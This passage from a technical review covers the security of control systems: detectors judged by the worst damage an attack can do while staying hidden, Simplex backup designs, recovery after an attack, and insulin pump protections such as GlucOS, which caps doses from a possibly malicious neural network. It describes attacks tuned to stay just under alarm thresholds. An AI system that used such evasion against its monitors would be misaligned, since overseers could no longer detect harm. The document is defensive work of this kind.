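Each alarm threshold gives one point on the graph. To find the damage, engineers work out the most harmful attack that would not set off the alarm. To find the average time between false alarms, they run the detector on attack-free data and divide the duration by the number of false alarms. The better detector allows less damage for the same time between false alarms.

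The comparison can separate two common kinds of test. A stateless test judges each reading by itself and raises an alarm if the prediction error |*r*| exceeds a threshold τ. A stateful test keeps a running total of the errors:

*S*ₖ₊₁ = max(0, *S*ₖ + |*r*ₖ| − δ)

It raises an alarm when *S* exceeds τ. The allowance δ stops ordinary errors from building up.

In a hypothetical example, a glucose sensor sends a reading every five minutes, and the detector predicts each reading from the one before, so any false shift it misses carries into the next prediction. Ignoring ordinary sensor noise, a stateless test with a threshold of 10 mg/dL allows the readings to shift by another 10 mg/dL each time, or 120 mg/dL in an hour. A stateful test with a threshold of 10 mg/dL and an allowance of 2 mg/dL permits a single shift of 10 mg/dL plus 2 mg/dL with each reading, or 34 mg/dL in an hour. If each test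 raised six false alarms in 30 attack-free days, both would average one every five days.

| Time between false alarms | Stateless threshold | Largest hidden shift in an hour | Stateful threshold | Largest hidden shift in an hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 day | 6 | 72 mg/dL | 6 | 30 mg/dL |
| 5 days | 10 | 120 mg/dL | 10 | 34 mg/dL |
| 20 days | 15 | 180 mg/dL | 20 | 44 mg/dL |

If one unit of insulin lowers glucose by 40 mg/dL, a false rise of 120 mg/dL could make the pump give three unnecessary units, while a false rise of 34 would make it give less than one. Reducing false alarms from one every five days to one every 20 days would add 60 mg/dL to the hidden shift under the stateless test but only 10 under the stateful one.

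### Results from water plants and a simulated power grid

Urbina and colleagues applied the measure to a room-sized water treatment plant. Their stateful test caught every attack in the first round, so it would have scored perfectly in a conventional evaluation. They then tailored the attacks to the detector. When the detector used a linear model of the plant, an attacker could push the water's pH below 5, acidic enough to damage filters and pipes, in less than three minutes without being detected. With the most detailed nonlinear model, this took more than five minutes.

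In another part of the plant, a tank would overflow if its real level rose 0.3 m above the reported one. The stateful test prevented this with one false alarm every 170 minutes, while the stateless test prevented it only at thresholds so strict that it raised many false alarms. The 170-minute figure is a rough estimate, because it corresponds to only about three false alarms in the eight-hour attack-free run. At that rate, there would be eight or nine false alarms a day, which is tolerable in a staffed plant but not for someone wearing an insulin pump.

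The stateful test also did better on data from a working US water system with more than 100 controllers. Most earlier research had used stateless tests.

The damage an attack can do depends on the controller as well as the detector. In a simulated power grid, Urbina and colleagues let the attacker tamper with commands instead of readings. A controller that responded only to the current error left the grid's frequency permanently wrong. One that also responded to the accumulated error brought the frequency back to 60 Hz, although the temporary deviation could still be large. A developer who changes the controller would therefore have to repeat the evaluation, as Terrosi and colleagues recommend for accidental hazards.

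The 2025 review *Quantifying Security for Networked Control Systems* also focuses on physical damage instead of detection rates. But a limit on damage holds only against an attacker with the stated capabilities. Someone who controlled every sensor and actuator could make the readings match the predictions while driving the system into any state. The measure is also harder to apply to camera images, because no simple physical equation predicts the next image.

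### How the four strategies fare

A backup controller protects against a compromised primary controller, but not against false information about the world. *SoK* (Bulusu, 2025), a survey of resilience research, notes that the Simplex architecture does not address forged sensor readings or timing faults. In the earlier braking example, a sensor that read 3 m too high led to a crash at about 3 m/s. An attacker can choose a larger error, and one of 20 m would raise the crash speed to about 13 m/s.

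A command filter starts slowing the car earlier, but it plans to stop at the same false position, so the car again hits the obstacle at about 13 m/s.

Engineers can extend a filter's safety proof to some attacks by adding sensors. *Secure Safety Filter* (2025) describes a filter that keeps drones safe when up to a set number of sensors give false readings, even if nobody knows which ones. The software considers every combination of sensors that could be accurate and works out every state the drone could plausibly be in. It has to check 15 combinations for six sensors with two possibly false, and 38,760 for 20 sensors with six possibly false.

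Voting among the sensors is faster, but *Computationally Efficient Safe Control of Linear Systems under Severe Sensor Attacks* (2025) points out that the attacker's false state can win the vote when too many sensors are corrupt. The paper's method therefore keeps every plausible state instead of only the one with the most votes. Neither approach helps much with a wearable device that has only one sensor of each kind.

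The water tests show that an anomaly detector can limit the damage even when the attacker adapts. Its conventional test score doesn't measure that limit, so a buyer would need to know how the detector performs when there is no attack and how much damage the worst undetected attack could do, both at the same threshold.

Human supervision fails if the attacker controls what the supervisor sees. The Stuxnet malware damaged Iranian centrifuges while their operators' displays showed normal readings. Bulusu concludes that only a monitor that took its own physical measurements, such as motor vibration, could have detected the difference.

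An insulin user has some evidence that does not come from the worn sensor, because low glucose often causes symptoms and a finger-prick test measures glucose separately. But symptoms can come late or during sleep, and few people test their blood when the display looks normal.

### Simplex designs built for security

Several designs adapt Simplex to defend against attacks on the software. *S3A* (Mohan, Bak and colleagues, 2012) puts the backup controller and switching test on separate, trusted hardware, so that someone who takes over the main computer cannot change them. This hardware also measures how long the main control program takes to run. Control programs often have very regular running times, so an unexpected change can reveal foreign code before the machine behaves dangerously.

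The design was tested on a pendulum that a motor keeps upright. The timing check detected an intrusion within 5.7 microseconds. For ordinary Simplex, which watches only the pendulum, the paper's text gives a detection time of 100 milliseconds, but its table gives 10 milliseconds. The timing check was therefore about 17,500 or 1,750 times faster, depending on which figure is correct.

The gain applies only to attacks that change the running time, so a forged sensor reading could go undetected. Mohan and colleagues assume that nobody updates the system remotely, which is unrealistic for many wearable devices. And the backup protects only against dangers that engineers have written into the switching test. If that test did not cover rapid changes in motor speed, for example, malware could still wear out the motor.

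The trusted part needs protection too. *Assurance and Security for AI CPS* (de Niz, 2022) describes a design that gives the safety mechanism its own protected memory and guaranteed computing time. It also includes a fallback that does not depend on the failed sensor. A vehicle travelling at 20 m/s uses a laser sensor with a 20 m range. If the laser fails, the vehicle brakes at 10 m/s² until it reaches 10 m/s, then continues with a sonar that has a 5 m range. Slowing down takes 15 m, which leaves exactly the 5 m that the sonar can cover. This works if the system notices the failure at once, but it may not recognize a forged laser reading as a failure.

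### GlucOS: limiting a malicious insulin model

Venugopalan, Vijayanand and colleagues (2024) built GlucOS, a security-focused Simplex system for insulin delivery. The user can choose any glucose model, including a neural network, and the system is designed on the assumption that this model may be malicious.

The protection assumes that all correct dosing algorithms deliver about the same total amount of insulin over a long enough period, because the body's needs determine that amount. They differ mainly in timing. In each cycle, the primary model and a simple trusted model both calculate a dose, and the software compares the insulin attributable to each over the past three hours. The primary model's total may exceed the trusted model's by up to three hours' worth of background insulin, which is 3 units for someone who needs 1 unit an hour. If the difference exceeds this limit, the software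 reduces the dose.

The team tested the limit on 21 virtual patients, with a malicious model that gave ten times the proper dose.

| Model that proposes the dose | Limit | Average time in range |
|---|---|---|
| Normal neural network | Off | 88.4% |
| Normal neural network | On | 86.8% |
| Simple trusted model alone | – | 82.5% |
| Malicious model | Off | 0% |
| Malicious model | On | 78.2% |

Without the limit, the virtual patients' glucose was too low all the time, which would have killed real patients. The limit prevented this and reduced the normal model's performance by only 1.6 percentage points. It does not need to detect an attack, so evading detection does not help an attacker.

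However, the team tested extreme attacks, and a model that used its full allowance at the worst moments might do more harm than one that multiplied every dose. Venugopalan and colleagues also aimed to limit the time patients spent below 70 mg/dL to less than 4%, but they report only time in range for the protected system. Patients may have had dangerously low glucose for some of the remaining 22% of the time.

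A separate check compares the commands that reach the pump with those the main software issued. In a test with a pump attached to a stuffed animal, the check caught every altered, added or missing command. During a week of normal use by one person, it raised no false alarms.

Another check compares the user's glucose with what the calculations predict. If glucose falls at least 30 mg/dL an hour faster than expected, the system suspends insulin. If the difference lasts more than two hours, the system alerts the user and hands over control. In 90 days of use by one person, the difference exceeded the 30 mg/dL limit 9% of the time, but never for longer than 65 minutes. The team traced all five of the longer episodes from one week to exercise. Because natural deviations are this frequent, they could make an attack harder to notice.

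The user is the last safeguard. Six students with type 1 diabetes tried alerts that predict low glucose 15 minutes ahead, and their average time below 70 mg/dL fell from 2.7% to 1.6% over two months. The trial had no control group, so it shows only that the alerts may help people avoid low glucose. It also included no attacks, so it doesn't show whether the alerts protect against them.

GlucOS assumes that the glucose sensor and pump hardware are trustworthy. A forged reading would give false data to the trusted model, the glucose check and the alerts all at once. The system therefore protects against a malicious AI model much better than against a compromised sensor.

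### Recovery after detection

Detecting an attack does not undo its effects. If a system drifts at a steady rate until it regains control, then

deviation = rate of drift × (detection delay + recovery time)

A drone falling at 2 m/s loses 8 m if it takes 3 seconds to detect an attack and another second to recover. That drop is safe only if the drone is high enough, so a short detection delay is not enough to show that the drone is safe without its fall speed, recovery time and height.

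Insulin makes recovery harder because it can keep lowering glucose for hours after the pump stops. Suppose a compromised pump gives one extra unit every five minutes and a monitor stops it after 15 minutes. If each unit lowers glucose by 40 mg/dL, the three extra units can lower it by about 120 mg/dL in total. Recovery therefore depends on the user eating enough sugar to offset them.

Researchers have begun to combine attack detection with recovery. *Active Bayesian Inference for Robust Control under Sensor False Data Injection Attacks* (2026) describes software that estimates the probability that each sensor is compromised and disables the suspicious ones. It can also make small control movements chosen to reveal which sensors are wrong. The evaluation used a pendulum, and such tests would be harder to justify in a system that controls insulin doses.

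Another approach replaces the suspect reading with a prediction from a physical model. *Robust and Efficient AI-Based Attack Recovery in Autonomous Drones* (2025) reports that its method returned a drone to a safe height faster and more accurately than two earlier methods. Predictions get worse over time, so this is only a temporary measure while the drone lands or restores a trusted sensor.

*MDRC* (2026) applies a recovery method to traffic signals with corrupted sensors, and considers both adaptive and non-adaptive attackers. The method relies on a separate detector to trigger it, so recovery would not start if the detector missed an attack.

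How fast a part must recover depends on the rest of the system. *A Scalable Design Approach to Resilient Architectures for Interconnected Cyber-Physical Systems* (2025) derives a safety condition that links the recovery times of connected parts. It checks the condition on a case study of temperature control in a three-room building, under several attack scenarios. An average recovery time could look acceptable even if one part recovers too slowly.

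Recovering from an attack can also expose a system to further attacks. *Robust Recovery and Control of Cyber-physical Discrete Event Systems under Actuator Attacks* (2025) excludes recovery routes that would do this. A test that ends when the first attack stops would not reveal this risk.

These studies use different machines, attackers and measures, so their results can't be used to rank the methods. *RobResilience* (2026), which simulates attacks on a robot, still describes adaptive responses and graceful degradation during operation as comparatively under-explored.

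### Wearable medical devices

Wearable devices have little room for spare sensors, powerful security software or heavy shielding. Ngabonziza and colleagues point out that encrypting the wireless link is not enough, because the sensor or the receiving device may already be compromised. A compromised sensor could still send false readings over an encrypted link.

The attacker can also be the user. Patients whose treatment for addiction, obesity or type 2 diabetes depends on their behaviour may want their data to look better than it is, though designers usually assume that patients have no reason to deceive their own devices. A password does not prevent this, because the patient has legitimate access.

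Ngabonziza and colleagues propose learning how a patient's signals, such as heart rhythm, blood pressure and pulse, normally relate to one another. False data in one signal should then be inconsistent with the others. They present this as a research direction and do not measure how much falsified data it would catch. The check would run in the cloud and control what enters the patient's health record, so it would not by itself stop a pump from acting on a false reading.

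A device that cannot receive software updates keeps every weakness it was sold with, but updates can also give attackers a way in. Ngabonziza and colleagues warn that some medical devices do not verify where an update came from, so a breach at the manufacturer could reach patients' devices.

The recall of some Medtronic MiniMed insulin pumps shows the second danger. In June 2019, the FDA warned that someone near certain older models might be able to change their settings wirelessly and make them deliver too much or too little insulin. Medtronic could not adequately fix the pumps with an update, so it recalled them and offered replacements. It had identified about 4,000 US patients who might be using the affected pumps. The FDA knew of no resulting injuries, but that is weak evidence about what an attacker might do later.

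US law now addresses these problems before sale. Since March 2023, section 524B of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act has required applications for internet-capable devices with software to include:

- a plan for finding and fixing vulnerabilities after sale, including a way for outsiders to report them
- processes that give reasonable assurance of security, with regular updates and faster ones for critical weaknesses
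- a list of the device's software components, including open-source and purchased ones

The component list helps a manufacturer find out whether a newly discovered weakness affects its pumps. In its guidance, the FDA also asks manufacturers for a threat model and security test results. It advises them to assess security risks by how easily someone could exploit a weakness, because they cannot estimate the probability of an attack from past records.

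Under these requirements, the manufacturer must explain how its chosen protection would withstand an attack and how the company would repair the device later. The requirements do not prescribe a filter, detector or backup controller.

### Where safety and security conflict

An attacker may want to trigger an automatic stop. Bulusu notes that medical systems often accept false alarms and shut down cautiously. This makes sense for accidental faults. Too much insulin, for example, can kill within hours, while too little usually takes days. But someone who can trigger the alarm at will can withhold treatment. Venugopalan and colleagues found that stopping insulin could be dangerous for a user who already had high glucose and too little active insulin, so a secure response has to consider the patient's condition.

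Urbina and colleagues suggest judging automatic responses by the damage a false response causes instead of by the number of false alarms. For an insulin pump, testers could trigger the automatic stop at the worst moment, such as just after a large meal, and record how high glucose rises before someone intervenes. If it rises dangerously high, the response is unsafe even if accidental false alarms are rare.

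Adding monitors can also give attackers more targets. *Graph Analytics for Cyber-Physical System Resilience Quantification* (2025) compares three designs for a water treatment system. The design with the most sensors, pumps and controllers had the greatest potential to detect and absorb attacks, but its complexity could expose more critical points. Copies of the same component can share a weakness, so *Synergistic Simplex* (2026) favours using different algorithms or different kinds of sensor.

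The position of a monitor also matters. *Execution-Time Validation of Context-Carrying Action Intents in Industrial Cyber-Physical Systems* (D'Agati, Tricomi and colleagues, 2026) studies commands that become outdated before a machine carries them out, for instance because an operator has paused the line. When the final check used a copy of the machine's state, it missed pauses that came between a few and more than 100 milliseconds after the command. A check inside the controller that held the original state closed this gap. The study did not test attacks, but such a gap would matter more than its average length suggests if an attacker could choose the timing.

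The GlucOS team faced a similar choice. They first put the low-glucose alerts in a separate app to keep the trusted software small. The app received its data through the cloud, so a participant who lost internet access on a canoe trip also lost the alerts. The team then moved the alerts into the trusted software, which made them more dependable but gave the team more code to secure.

Better detection may also require more private data. Meal times, location and exercise records could help distinguish a forged glucose rise from a real one, but collecting them creates another target for attackers. How much data a check needs depends on its design. The GlucOS alerts need only the last 20 minutes of glucose readings and run on the user's phone, while the check proposed by Ngabonziza and colleagues would send every stream of a patient's data to the cloud.
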